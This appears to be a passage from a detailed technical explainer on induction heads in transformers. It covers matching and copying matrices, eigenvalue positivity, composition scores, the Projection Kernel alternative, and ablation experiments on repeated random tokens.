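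More seriously, the score doesn't test the OV circuit, so a head could score 1 and still write a vector that no induction head reads. Song and colleagues therefore use separate measures for what the head writes. Their token matching ratio multiplies the first head's OV matrix by the second head's QK matrix and counts how many tokens match their own record more strongly than any other token's. It uses only the weights, so it doesn't measure where the first head attends.

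The score can also miss heads that attend to the previous token only on certain inputs. Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "776" to "1" in "1776" and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The same head attends from each newline to an earlier newline. It would probably score low on random tokens.

### How real heads depart from the ideal

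The previous-token head in Anthropic's two-layer model also attends, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the token two back, which tie for second place in the sum of cosines. Small amounts of attention to these positions do little harm, as with the 90/10 head in the earlier worked example. Attention to the start token weakens the record of the previous token but doesn't add a false match with an ordinary token.

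Head 0.0 in Redwood's model mostly attends to the previous token, but it has more specific exceptions. From " to" it sometimes attends to the current token, and from " Barcelona" in one text it attends substantially to the start token. In "I’ve", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two byte tokens, and the head skips both to attend from "ve" to "I". When the previous token is "a", it attends two tokens back, and from a full stop it often attends more than usual to the full stop itself. The Redwood researchers captured part of this with a simple rule that treats a position as atypical if the token before it is "a", "an" or part of a curly quotation mark, or if the current token is "." or "to". Using this rule slightly improved their account of the model's loss.

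A first-layer head's attention score depends only on the source and destination tokens and their positions, so these exceptions must come from the tokens themselves. If the keys for "a" and the apostrophe bytes score low for every destination, the head attends to nearby positions instead. This may even be useful. In "such a mess", the second-layer key at "mess" would contain information about "such", so a later "such" could attend directly to "mess". A later "a" could no longer do so, but so many words can follow "a" that the match would help little with prediction.

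With position embeddings alone, the TransformerLens head cannot attend from position 1 to position 0. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* also reports that induction fails at the start of the text. If A B appears just after the start token, the model gives B an average probability of 0.055 when A appears again. If A replaces the start token at position 0, the probability falls to 0.0000072. The post's tentative explanation is that the model was always trained with a start token. The attention pattern may not be the only cause, since the problem could also be in the previous-token head's values or in the induction head's queries and keys.

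### One record, several readers

The previous-token head adds one vector to the residual stream at each position, and any number of second-layer heads can build keys from that vector. Several induction heads can therefore use the same previous-token head, as they do in Anthropic's model, each with its own matching and copying matrices.

Larger models have several previous-token heads and several induction heads, which seem to share a common format for passing information. Song and colleagues estimated a 50-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream from the QK matrices of its induction heads. When they restricted a quarter of the model's attention heads to computing attention from this subspace alone, the model continued repeated sequences almost as accurately as before. When they instead removed only this subspace from those heads' attention computation, accuracy fell sharply.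 Exchanging QK matrices among the induction heads reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that these heads read previous-token information in much the same way.

The head's attention pattern alone doesn't show its role in the induction circuit. The pattern would look the same if the head helped predict the next word from the last two tokens or joined the pieces of a split word. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who overlooked K-composition would completely misunderstand the head's role.

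They add that gradient-based attribution, which measures an input's importance by the effect of a very small change to it, could make the same mistake. When an induction head puts 99.8% of its attention on B, a small change in B's score changes that weight by only about 0.002 times as much. The method would assign little importance to the record of A, even though the head attends to B because of it.

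Luger and colleagues traced a similar case in Claude Haiku 3.5, where a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head was responding to those features, which can't be inferred from the token "a" alone.

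## Reading the matching and copying circuits from the weights

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can check whether a pair of heads has the structure that induction requires, without running the model on any text. The check uses two token-to-token matrices from the derivation:

M_match = W_E^T W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E

M_copy = W_U W_OV^ind W_E

The matching matrix, M_match, is the K-composition term. The copying matrix, M_copy, is the induction head's path from a source token to the logits. Individual entries of W_QK or W_OV mean little because the dimensions of the residual stream have no labels. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In a token-to-token matrix such as M_match or M_copy, each row and column corresponds to a token.

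### Rows, columns and the diagonal

| | Matching matrix | Copying matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Row | current token, at the destination | token whose logit changes |
| Column | token just before the source | token at the source |
| Diagonal entry | score when the two tokens are the same | a token's effect on its own logit |
| The softmax compares entries within | a row | a column |

At the second "urs" in the Dursley passage, the head's score for the first "ley" is the diagonal entry in the "urs" row of M_match. The head then adds the "ley" column of M_copy to the logits, which raises "ley" the most if the diagonal entry is the largest in that column. Induction has to work for any token, so both matrices should have a dominant diagonal.

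Adding the same number to every entry in a row of M_match, or in a column of M_copy, changes the matrix but not the model's behaviour, because the softmax depends only on differences between its inputs. Elhage and colleagues make the related point that attention scores for different current tokens aren't comparable, and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

In the hand-built five-token model, M_match is 8 times the identity matrix and M_copy is 10 times the identity. W_OV^prev and W_QK^ind both have only zeros on their diagonals, because the model stores the previous token in separate dimensions. The match appears only in their product. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described the same arrangement in trained two-layer models, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The previous-token head's OV matrix copied information to a new subspace, and the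 induction head's QK matrix copied it back to the usual token embedding.

### Eigenvalues as a summary

With 2.5 billion entries per matrix, a list of the largest ones gives striking examples but doesn't show what a head does in general. Elhage and colleagues therefore summarise each matrix by its eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue λ, if

M v = λ v

An eigenvector v of M_copy is a weighted combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. Very roughly, the tokens in it raise one another's probability. They might be all the plural words, or one word with different capitalisation and spacing. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative weights, so they contrast two sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words. A positive eigenvalue then means that tokens raise the logits of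 others in their own set and lower the logits of those in the opposite set. For M_match, a positive eigenvalue means that a combination of tokens in the query gives a positive score to the same combination in the key, which Olsson and colleagues call "same-matching".

The summary statistic, here called positivity, is

positivity = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score runs from −1 to 1. If all the eigenvalues are real, a score of 0.5 means that the positive ones make up three quarters of the total magnitude. One large negative eigenvalue can outweigh many small positive ones.

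Eigenvalues can also be complex when a matrix rotates some directions into others. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but increase the denominator. The pair for a 90-degree rotation has a = 0, so it only moves the score towards zero. Nanda, who gives this formula in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, calls it "a bit of a hack" that seems to work well in practice.

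For comparison, Elhage and colleagues use Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. The eigenvalues of these matrices lie symmetrically around zero, and most are complex. A 64 by 64 matrix has about seven real eigenvalues on average. An untrained head's OV circuit is a product of random matrices rather than a Ginibre matrix, but they found that its eigenvalues had much the same distribution.

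The positivity of a 64 by 64 Ginibre matrix has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.02, so even a score of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance. Such a score only rules out random weights, though, because training might produce positive eigenvalues for reasons unrelated to induction.

### Reducing 50,000 dimensions to 64

Each of these matrices takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and computing its eigenvalues directly would be very slow. But its rank is at most 64. The copying matrix is a product AB, where A = W_U W_O has 50,000 rows and 64 columns, and B = W_V W_E has 64 rows and 50,000 columns.

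Suppose ABv = λv and λ is not zero. Multiplying both sides by B gives

BA (Bv) = λ (Bv)

Bv can't be zero, since ABv would then be zero too. So λ is also an eigenvalue of BA, and the same argument works in the other direction. The two products therefore have the same nonzero eigenvalues, which Elhage and colleagues write as λ(AB) = λ(BA). BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O is only 64 by 64, so at least 49,936 eigenvalues of M_copy are zero, and they don't affect the score.

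For the matching matrix, one can make the split at the induction head's queries, with A = W_E^T W_Q^T. The small matrix is then

BA = W_K W_OV^prev (W_E W_E^T) W_Q^T

where W_K and W_Q belong to the induction head. The bracketed part is the same for every pair of heads, so one needs to compute it only once. TransformerLens uses this kind of factoring to score the full OV circuits of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small within a few seconds.

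An even simpler score leaves out the embeddings and uses the eigenvalues of W_OV alone. These show whether a head preserves directions in the residual stream, which is not the same as whether it raises a token's own logit, because a token's embedding and unembedding can point in different directions. Nanda computed the score both ways for GPT-2 small and found the results highly but not perfectly correlated, with some outlying heads he could not explain.

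### Where the induction heads fall

Elhage and colleagues plotted QK positivity against OV positivity for the heads of their two-layer model. All the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both scores are high, as the two-head account predicts.

Positive eigenvalues in the K-composition term are much more specific evidence of an induction head than high OV positivity, because they involve a particular first-layer head and have no counterpart in a one-layer model. High OV positivity is necessary for induction but does little to distinguish induction heads from other heads. In the one-layer model mentioned earlier, 10 of 12 heads appeared to be copying heads, although a one-layer model has no induction heads. If copying were equally common in the second layer, three heads picked at random would all be copying heads more than half the time.

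Elhage and colleagues caution that their result might simply reflect how they picked the heads. They first noticed these heads because of their unusually high K-composition with the previous-token head, and the test then examined the K-composition term.

They reply that a large K-composition term need not be positive. Composition scores measure size using a matrix norm, which ignores sign. If we multiply an induction head's W_K by −1, its composition score stays the same, but every eigenvalue of M_match changes sign and a positivity of 1 becomes −1. The altered head would avoid attending to sources that follow an earlier copy of the current token, yet it would still have been selected. The selection also did not use the induction heads' OV circuits, so it gave no reason to expect their eigenvalues to be positive either.

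A later correction to the paper reported that a bug in the team's software had affected the composition scores, so that for K-composition they measured the norm of a product such as W_K W_OV^prev W_Q^T. Apart from the embeddings, this is the same small matrix whose eigenvalues the test examines, so the selection was closer to the test than the team realised when they wrote their reply. The reply still holds, because the norm of this matrix doesn't depend on its sign either.

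Olsson and colleagues provide a check that doesn't rely on picking heads by composition. In small attention-only models, they compared statistics from the weights with each head's behaviour on test sequences. OV positivity correlated well with measured copying. For matching, they combined the K-composition terms of all earlier heads, as follows:

1. Measure how much each earlier head attends to the previous token, on average, over an example text.
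2. Compute the head's K-composition matrix with each of those earlier heads.
3. Add these matrices together, weighting each by the earlier head's score from step 1.
4. Take the trace of the sum, which is the total of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues.

This trace correlated well with measured prefix matching. The result is stronger than the corner plot in one respect, because it relates the weights to a graded measure of behaviour across many heads. Step 1 requires running the model, so the statistic isn't computed from the weights alone.

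### Cases where positivity misleads

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a matrix copies every token. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this:

M = [[4, 3], [−2, −1]]

The eigenvalues of M are 2 and 1, so positivity is at its maximum of 1. But the second column of M is (3, −1), so if M is a copying matrix, attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 3 and lowers the second token's own logit by 1.

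The cause is that the eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), are only about 11 degrees apart. To write the second token, (0, 1), in terms of them, one has to take the first and subtract three times the second, so that large components nearly cancel. M doubles the first eigenvector and leaves the second as it is, which upsets the cancellation:

2 (3, −2) − 3 (1, −1) = (3, −1)

If M is a matching matrix, however, it works for both tokens. The softmax compares entries within a row, and the diagonal entry is larger in both rows (4 against 3 in the first, −1 against −2 in the second). The negative diagonal entry causes a problem only if another source, such as the start token, has a higher score.

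The next table applies several statistics to this matrix and three others.

| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Positivity | Trace | Positive diagonal entries | Largest in column (copying) | Largest in row (matching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| [[4, 3], [−2, −1]] | 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| [[1, 2], [2, 1]] | 3, −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
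| [[−1, −2], [−2, −1]] | 1, −3 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The last matrix is the identity with 2 subtracted from every entry. It gives the same output as the identity after the softmax, but its positivity is −0.5. Subtracting each column's mean from a copying matrix, or each row's mean from a matching matrix, brings the positivity back to 1 in this case. It doesn't fix the second matrix, which becomes [[3, 2], [−3, −2]] when its column means are subtracted. The eigenvalues are then 1 and 0, so the positivity is still 1.

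Positive eigenvalues also don't distinguish copying a token from copying one of its attributes. A head that transmits only whether a word is singular or plural would have a copying matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue, which is positive. The head would therefore score 1, even though attending to "cats" would raise the logit for "dogs" as much as the logit for "cats". Elhage and colleagues often saw heads in slightly larger models that copied some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. They regard this as copying in a meaningful sense, though such a head could not repeat a sequence of random tokens.

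### Alternatives to positivity

The trace is the simplest alternative. It ignores all off-diagonal entries, so it can't show whether a token raises some other token more than itself, and a few very large diagonal entries can dominate it. It also depends on the overall size of the weights, whereas positivity would not change if all the weights grew by the same factor. When Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small) partway through training, the curves of their trace statistic bent visibly. They consider the bend unrelated to the formation of induction heads.

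*ReDeEP* (2024), a paper on detecting false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents, uses the trace to estimate the share of positive eigenvalues. It does this because computing eigenvalues takes a lot of computation in large models, but reducing the matrix to the head dimension avoids most of that computation.

The paper refines its estimate with the Gershgorin circle theorem. By this theorem, the distance from every eigenvalue to some diagonal entry is at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For a full token-to-token matrix, that sum is very large. In the earlier example with random 64-dimensional vectors and a match strength of 16, each diagonal entry is 16 and the sum is about 80,000, so the theorem can't determine the sign of any eigenvalue.

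Song and colleagues use a diagonal score that corrects the trace for scale. It takes the average diagonal entry of W_QK W_OV^prev, subtracts the average of all the entries and divides by their standard deviation. In large language models, pairs drawn from the ten highest-ranked previous-token heads and the ten highest-ranked induction heads had larger diagonals than random pairs of circuits. Comparing against random pairs is more useful than comparing against random weights, because both sets of pairs come from trained models. But the score leaves out the embeddings, so it gives directions that tokens rarely use as much weight as those they use often.

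Counting positive diagonal entries weights all tokens equally, so a few large entries can't dominate. Elhage and colleagues found that the diagonals of their copying matrices were skewed strongly positive. But in the third matrix in the table, both diagonal entries are positive even though each token raises the other's logit more than its own.

The remaining test counts how often the diagonal entry is the largest in its column, for copying, or in its row, for matching. This comes closest to what induction requires. It catches the failures of the second and third matrices, and also the head that copies only plurality. Elhage and colleagues suggest also accepting a diagonal entry among the k largest, because a token may raise the score of a variant of itself with different capitalization or a leading space.

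This test also has weaknesses. It ignores margins, so an entry of 0.02 in a row of 0.01s counts as a success, although a head with such small scores would spread its attention almost evenly. It can be too strict for matching, since the correct token only has to outscore the other tokens in the current text, not the whole vocabulary. It also gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones. Elhage and colleagues found that all these measures pointed towards copying in the heads they examined, but they did not consider any of them a fully robust definition.

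### From weights to behaviour on real text

None of these statistics measures how much a circuit contributes to the model's predictions. Positivity is a ratio, so it would still be 1 if every entry of M_match were a thousand times smaller, even though the match would then have almost no effect on attention. Even a large term may matter little if other terms in the attention score outweigh it. M_match also leaves out any attention the previous-token head gives to tokens other than the previous one.

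The copying matrix is similarly simplified, since it covers only the source token's embedding and leaves out what the first-layer heads add at that position. Other heads can also duplicate or cancel what the induction head writes. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may even have a weight of zero for some token because another head already handles that token. One head's weights are therefore an unreliable guide to what the whole model does with that token.

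Such a reading can be tested against the head's output on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) does this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the probability of tokens it attends to. For a head like this, the diagonal entries of the copying matrix should be the most negative in their columns. GPT-2 small also has MLP layers, so the matrix includes the first one, which changes the embeddings before later heads read them. The researchers selected pairs of positions in web text between which the head's attention was large. In 78.24% of those pairs, the source token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. The prediction from the weights was correct about the direction of the head's effect in most cases, but the experiment covered only positions where the head attended strongly, and it didn't measure how much the model's loss depends on the head.

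## Composition scores: measuring which heads feed which

The matching matrix describes one pair of heads, so a researcher has to know which pair to examine before computing it. In Anthropic's two-layer model, each of the twelve second-layer heads could build its queries, keys or values from the output of any of the twelve first-layer heads, which makes 432 possible connections. Elhage and colleagues measure each one with a composition score, a single number computed from the weights alone.

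For an earlier head and a later head, the three scores are

Q-composition: ‖(W_QK^late)^T W_OV^early‖ / (‖W_QK^late‖ ‖W_OV^early‖)

K-composition: ‖W_QK^late W_OV^early‖ / (‖W_QK^late‖ ‖W_OV^early‖)

V-composition: ‖W_OV^late W_OV^early‖ / (‖W_OV^late‖ ‖W_OV^early‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In an attention score, W_QK has the destination vector on its left and the source vector on its right. The K score therefore puts the earlier head's output on the right of W_QK, and the Q score transposes W_QK before doing the same.

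Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, interpret a matrix's Frobenius norm as the typical (root-mean-square) length of its outputs when its inputs favour no direction. The numerator of the K score therefore measures the typical length of such an input after it passes through the earlier head's OV circuit and then into the later head's keys. Dividing by the two matrices' norms removes the effect of the weights' overall size. A high K score means that the later head's keys depend strongly on the directions the earlier head writes to.

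In the hand-built five-token model, the K score between the two heads is 0.45, while the Q and V scores are both zero. The previous-token head writes only to dimensions 6 to 10, and only the induction head's keys read those dimensions. This perfect circuit scores just 0.45 because that is the highest possible score for two heads that each use five directions equally.

### What unrelated heads would score

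A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into components. Each component measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a strength (the singular value) and writes it along another direction. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. One of Anthropic's heads has 64 such components in each of its two circuits. In these terms, the K score satisfies

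score² = Σ_ij p_i q_j cos² θ_ij

Here θ_ij is the angle between the i-th direction the later head's keys read and the j-th direction the earlier head writes. The weight p_i is the share of the later head's total squared strength that belongs to its i-th component, and q_j is the corresponding share for the earlier head's j-th component. Each set of weights adds up to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines.

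Suppose the two heads are unrelated, so that their directions are random. The squared cosines between a direction and the 768 perpendicular axes of the residual stream always add up to 1, so if no axis is favoured, each is 1/768 on average. The squared score is a weighted average of such terms, so its expected value is also 1/768, or 1 divided by the width of the stream, whatever the singular values are. The score itself is therefore about 1/√768, or 0.036.

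Elhage and colleagues subtract this baseline, which they estimate from random matrices of the same shapes. Without the subtraction, every pair of unrelated heads would appear weakly connected, by an amount that depends on the model's width. At a width of 128, for example, unrelated heads would score about 0.088.

The baseline is also larger than it looks, because 64-dimensional heads can score close to 1 only if a few of their components dominate. If all 64 components are equally strong, two heads that use exactly the same directions score only 1/√64, or 0.125. The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* explains that 1 is the upper limit because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms. It also describes a tighter limit that Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed. To get the new denominator, they pair the two matrices' singular values from largest to smallest, multiply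 each pair, and take the square root of the sum of the squared products. With this denominator, the hand-built circuit scores 1. Unrelated heads with 64 equal components would score about 0.29, so the baseline still matters.

### The 2021 diagram and its correction

The 2021 paper drew the scores as lines between first-layer and second-layer heads. The diagram showed K-composition between the previous-token head and several second-layer heads, which turned out to be the induction heads, and no other significant composition of any kind. Elhage and colleagues concluded that most heads in the model were not significantly involved in composition and could be regarded as a larger collection of skip-trigrams. They speculated that a couple of induction heads were useful enough to displace some skip-trigram heads, and that no other form of composition was useful enough to do so.

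The diagram was wrong, because of a bug in a library the team had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. The team had accidentally applied the eigenvalue shortcut from the previous section, which replaces AB with BA, to the Frobenius norm, which depends on singular values instead. Two small matrices show the difference:

A = [[1, 3], [0, 0]], B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

AB = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], BA = [[1, 3], [0, 0]]

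Both products have eigenvalues 1 and 0, but the norm of AB is 1, while the norm of BA is √10, or about 3.2. A valid shortcut is to compute the squared norm of AB as the trace of (A^T A)(B B^T). For a pair of attention heads, these two factors can be 64 by 64.

For K-composition, the intended quantity was the norm of

W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head and W_O and W_V to the earlier one. The library moved factors from one end of this product to the other and computed the norm of either W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T or W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O. Both of these contain W_V W_Q^T, which measures how far the earlier head's values and the later head's queries read from the same directions. In the intended product, W_Q^T and W_V stand at opposite ends and never meet.

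The accidental measure was therefore high only when the later head's keys read what the earlier head wrote and its queries read the same kind of information that the earlier head had moved. An induction head meets both conditions because it compares the current token with a copied token. Other forms of K-composition can fail the second condition. If the induction head in the hand-built model took its queries from dimensions 6 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, it would compare the token before the destination with the token before the source. The correct K score would still be 0.45, but the accidental one would be zero.

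Elhage and colleagues published a corrected figure and explained the bug, which affected only this diagram. K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but the new figure also shows other composition. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. They acknowledge that the model has more composition than they had thought.

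The two-head mechanism still holds after the correction, but it describes these particular heads less completely. The score doesn't show what the extra connection does. One possibility is that the additional head spreads its attention evenly over the four preceding tokens and its K-composition term also matches identical tokens. Each of the four positions after an earlier A would then get a quarter of the full match score. The induction head would still attend most to the token directly after A, because the previous-token head's term favours that token alone, but it would also give some weight to nearby positions. This could help when a passage recurs with a word added or missing. Elhage and colleagues say only that the extra composition fits their observation that induction heads in other models often use more complex circuits than the minimal one.

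### Looking for the same connections in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested whether the composition score could identify pairs that earlier experiments had shown to interact. It could not do so reliably, because known pairs often scored no higher than a random head would.

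They then computed the score one component at a time, using the singular value decomposition to split a head's matrix into 64 parts. This worked well for a circuit that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The model reaches the answer, "Mary", partly through inhibition heads, which stop a later "mover" head from attending to "John". Inhibition head 8.6 affects the queries of mover head 9.9, and one of head 8.6's 64 components had a composition score five standard deviations above the head's average. Similarly, for value composition, two components of head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, stood out in its connection to the inhibition heads.

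Merullo and colleagues also checked that the query channels matter. They set the strongest-scoring component of an inhibition head to zero and measured how much the mover head still favored "Mary" over "John". The preference generally fell by 7 to 14%, although removing the component from head 7.3 alone had little effect.

For key composition, *Talking Heads* examined previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 and found no component that stood out. This is evidence against a low-rank signal, but it doesn't show that the two heads fail to compose. The inhibition signal studied in the same paper mainly indicates whether to avoid the first name or the second, which a single direction can carry. An induction circuit has to convey which of 50,000 tokens came before, and one or two directions could not keep so many tokens apart. Under the two-head account, the signal should be spread over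 many components, which is consistent with the 50-dimensional subspace that Song and colleagues found for GPT-2's induction heads. But a spread-out signal is harder to distinguish from the baseline, and *Talking Heads* offers no weight edit for key composition comparable to the one for the inhibition heads.

### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that part of the problem is the score itself. The weights p_i and q_j give most of the influence to directions with large singular values, so a few of these directions can determine the result. In GPT-2 small, the norms of the weight matrices also change with depth, with QK norms largest in the first layer and smaller in later ones, while OV norms grow.

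Their other objection is that the score depends on how one writes down the weights. If an earlier head writes along (1, 1) and a later head reads along (1, 1), their composition score is 1. Dividing the first coordinate of what the earlier head writes by 10, and multiplying the first coordinate of what the later head reads by 10, changes the directions to (0.1, 1) and (10, 1). Their dot product is still 2, so the same signal passes between the heads, but the score falls to 0.20. Researchers make this kind of change when they merge the learned weights of layer normalisation into the adjacent matrices.

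As an alternative, they propose the Projection Kernel, which compares only the subspaces that two heads use. For K-composition, one subspace contains everything the earlier head can write (the columns of W_O), and the other contains everything the later head's keys can read (the rows of W_K). The comparison uses principal angles:

1. Find a vector in each subspace such that the angle between the two is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle, θ_1.
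2. Repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, which gives θ_2.
3. Continue until there are 64 angles.

The Projection Kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_64

The overlap between two subspaces ranges from 0 if they are perpendicular to 64 if they are identical. If they share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap equals the number of shared directions. For randomly oriented heads, its expected value is 64²/768, or about 5.3. The next table compares the two measures for heads whose components are all equally strong.

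| Relation between the two heads | Projection Kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| No shared directions | 0 | 0 |
| 1 shared direction | 1 | 0.016 |
| Random orientation | 5.3 | 0.036 |
| 16 shared directions | 16 | 0.063 |
| All 64 directions shared | 64 | 0.125 |

The two measures always rank pairs in the same order when strengths are equal, but they can disagree when strengths differ. If two heads share a single direction that accounts for half of each one's total squared strength, the composition score is 0.5, far above the baseline, while the Projection Kernel is 1, below what random heads would get. In principle, the composition score is better suited to a strong signal in one direction, and the Projection Kernel to a signal spread over many directions, as in induction.

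The Projection Kernel still depends partly on how the weights are written. Rotating the residual stream leaves it unchanged, but stretching one coordinate changes the angles between subspaces, which changes the score. In the example with (1, 1), stretching lowers the score from 1 to 0.04.

### The two-layer comparison

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied both measures to attn-only-2l, the TransformerLens model with eight heads in each layer. They subtracted a baseline estimated from 64 pairs of random matrices and set negative results to zero. They used attention patterns to label the two strongest previous-token heads in the first layer and the two strongest induction heads in the second.

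The Projection Kernel was large for only two of the 64 pairs, the connections from each of the two previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was large for one of these connections but small for the other, and it was relatively high for many unrelated pairs. By this test, the composition score finds part of the circuit with a lot of noise, even in the type of small model Elhage and colleagues designed it for.

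Yamagiwa and colleagues judge the measures by whether they recover the expected connections, so a good result isn't fully independent proof that those connections exist. It is still informative, because the labels come from attention patterns and the scores come from weights. Two of the 64 pairs picked at random would both join a labelled previous-token head to a labelled induction head only about 0.3% of the time. The result doesn't explain why the second induction head had no strong connection to either previous-token head. It may be a weaker induction head, or its connection may use only a few directions.

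In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree overall but disagree about the highest-scoring pairs of heads, which are the ones researchers look at. For key connections, their rank correlation is 0.84 over all pairs but −0.11 among pairs in the top 3% by either measure. Both measures identify some connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, although the composition score identifies fewer.

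To compare the measures more systematically, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads by score and checked how well the top-ranked pairs matched heads with known roles, mostly in the "John and Mary" task. They also tested a simpler version of the composition score using only W_K and W_O. The table gives the results for key connections as the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

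| Model | Composition score | Composition score, W_K and W_O only | Projection Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.352 | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.157 | 0.261 | 0.283 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.275 | 0.379 | 0.369 |

The Projection Kernel beats the original score in all three models. But in BLOOM and Qwen2, most or all of the gain comes from leaving out W_Q and W_V, and ignoring the singular values adds little or nothing. The test also counts heads rather than connections, so a measure gets credit for a pair that includes a known head even if the two heads don't interact.

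### From a score to a working connection

In a two-layer attention-only model, a connection score of exactly zero would rule out that connection. No layers lie between the two heads, so a first-layer head can affect a second-layer head's attention only through the products in the scores, apart from small changes in the scale of layer normalisation. In GPT-2, MLP layers and other heads can pass information between two heads, so the two can interact even if neither reads the other's output directly. This may be one reason the scores are harder to interpret there.

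A low score is weaker evidence against a connection than a score of zero. Two heads can share one direction cleanly and still score below the random baseline, as the table of shared directions shows. Subtracting the baseline and setting negative values to zero would then remove a real connection from the diagram.

A high score can also be misleading because it leaves out the earlier head's attention pattern. If a previous-token head and a head that attends to the current token had identical OV matrices, they would have the same scores with every later head, but only the previous-token head could support induction. A similar case occurs in GPT-2 small, where head 4.7, which tends to attend to its own position, and previous-token head 4.11 both have large Projection Kernel values with the keys of many later heads. Not all of the heads that read from 4.11 are induction heads.

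The scores also treat all inputs as equally likely, but vectors in a real residual stream lie along some directions more often than others. A score may therefore reflect directions that two heads share but the stream rarely uses. Multiplying in the embeddings, as in the matching matrix, partly corrects for this. The eigenvalues of that matrix also give the sign, which a norm omits.

Composition scores are therefore most useful for choosing which heads to examine. They take so little compute that they can be calculated for every pair of heads, even at many points in training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) does this for the K-composition between two layers of heads. A high score shows that a later head can read what an earlier one writes, but measuring how much this affects the later head's attention requires running the model.

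## Ablations and architecture changes that test the circuit

Testing whether a model relies on the connection between the two heads requires changing the model and measuring the effect. A head is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and a component is sufficient, given the rest of the model, if adding it produces the behaviour. Anthropic's researchers published experiments of both kinds in 2021 and 2022.

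### Repeated random tokens

Elhage and colleagues first checked the heads' behaviour by drawing tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, repeating the sequence three times and plotting where each head attended. They weighted attention to each token by the length of its value vector, so that heads attending to the start token by default didn't dominate the plot. During the repeats, the induction heads attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

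Learned word statistics don't help here because every token is equally likely to follow every other. On the first pass, no model can have an expected loss below ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm). During a repeat, perfect induction would bring the loss close to zero.

A fall in loss would not be enough to show induction, however. If the repeated block has 25 different tokens, a head that copied them all equally, without matching anything, could reduce the loss to ln 25, or about 3.2 nats. The attention pattern rules this out, because an induction head has to attend specifically to the position just after the current token in each earlier copy of the block.

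Olsson and colleagues turned the test into a prefix-matching score. They repeated a block of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the share of attention that a head gave to the positions an induction head would attend to. A separate copying score measures how much of the head's total increase in logits goes to the token it attends to.

With blocks of 25 tokens, the right source is always 24 positions back, so a head that always attended that far back, regardless of the tokens, would also score highly on the test. Varying the block length would expose such a head. Because the whole block repeats, the test also can't distinguish a head that matches only the current token from one that also matches the tokens before it.

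The random-token test also does not identify the mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of the Q-composition route, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and the induction head attends to the next position. This produces the same attention pattern as K-composition, so the test cannot distinguish the two. The design of Anthropic's small models rules out the Q-composition route in those models. By itself, the test does not show that a previous-token head is either necessary or sufficient.

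### Limiting the depth of paths

The next experiment concerns paths to the output. If one holds the attention patterns fixed and sets aside layer normalisation, the logits of a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer are a sum of 169 terms:

logits(i) = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j + Σ_g Σ_f Σ_j (A^g A^f)_ij W_U W_OV^g W_OV^f W_E t_j

The first term is the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding. The second part has one term for each of the 24 heads h. The last part has 144 terms, one for each pair of a first-layer head f and a second-layer head g linked by V-composition. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs virtual attention heads because each has its own attention pattern and OV matrix.

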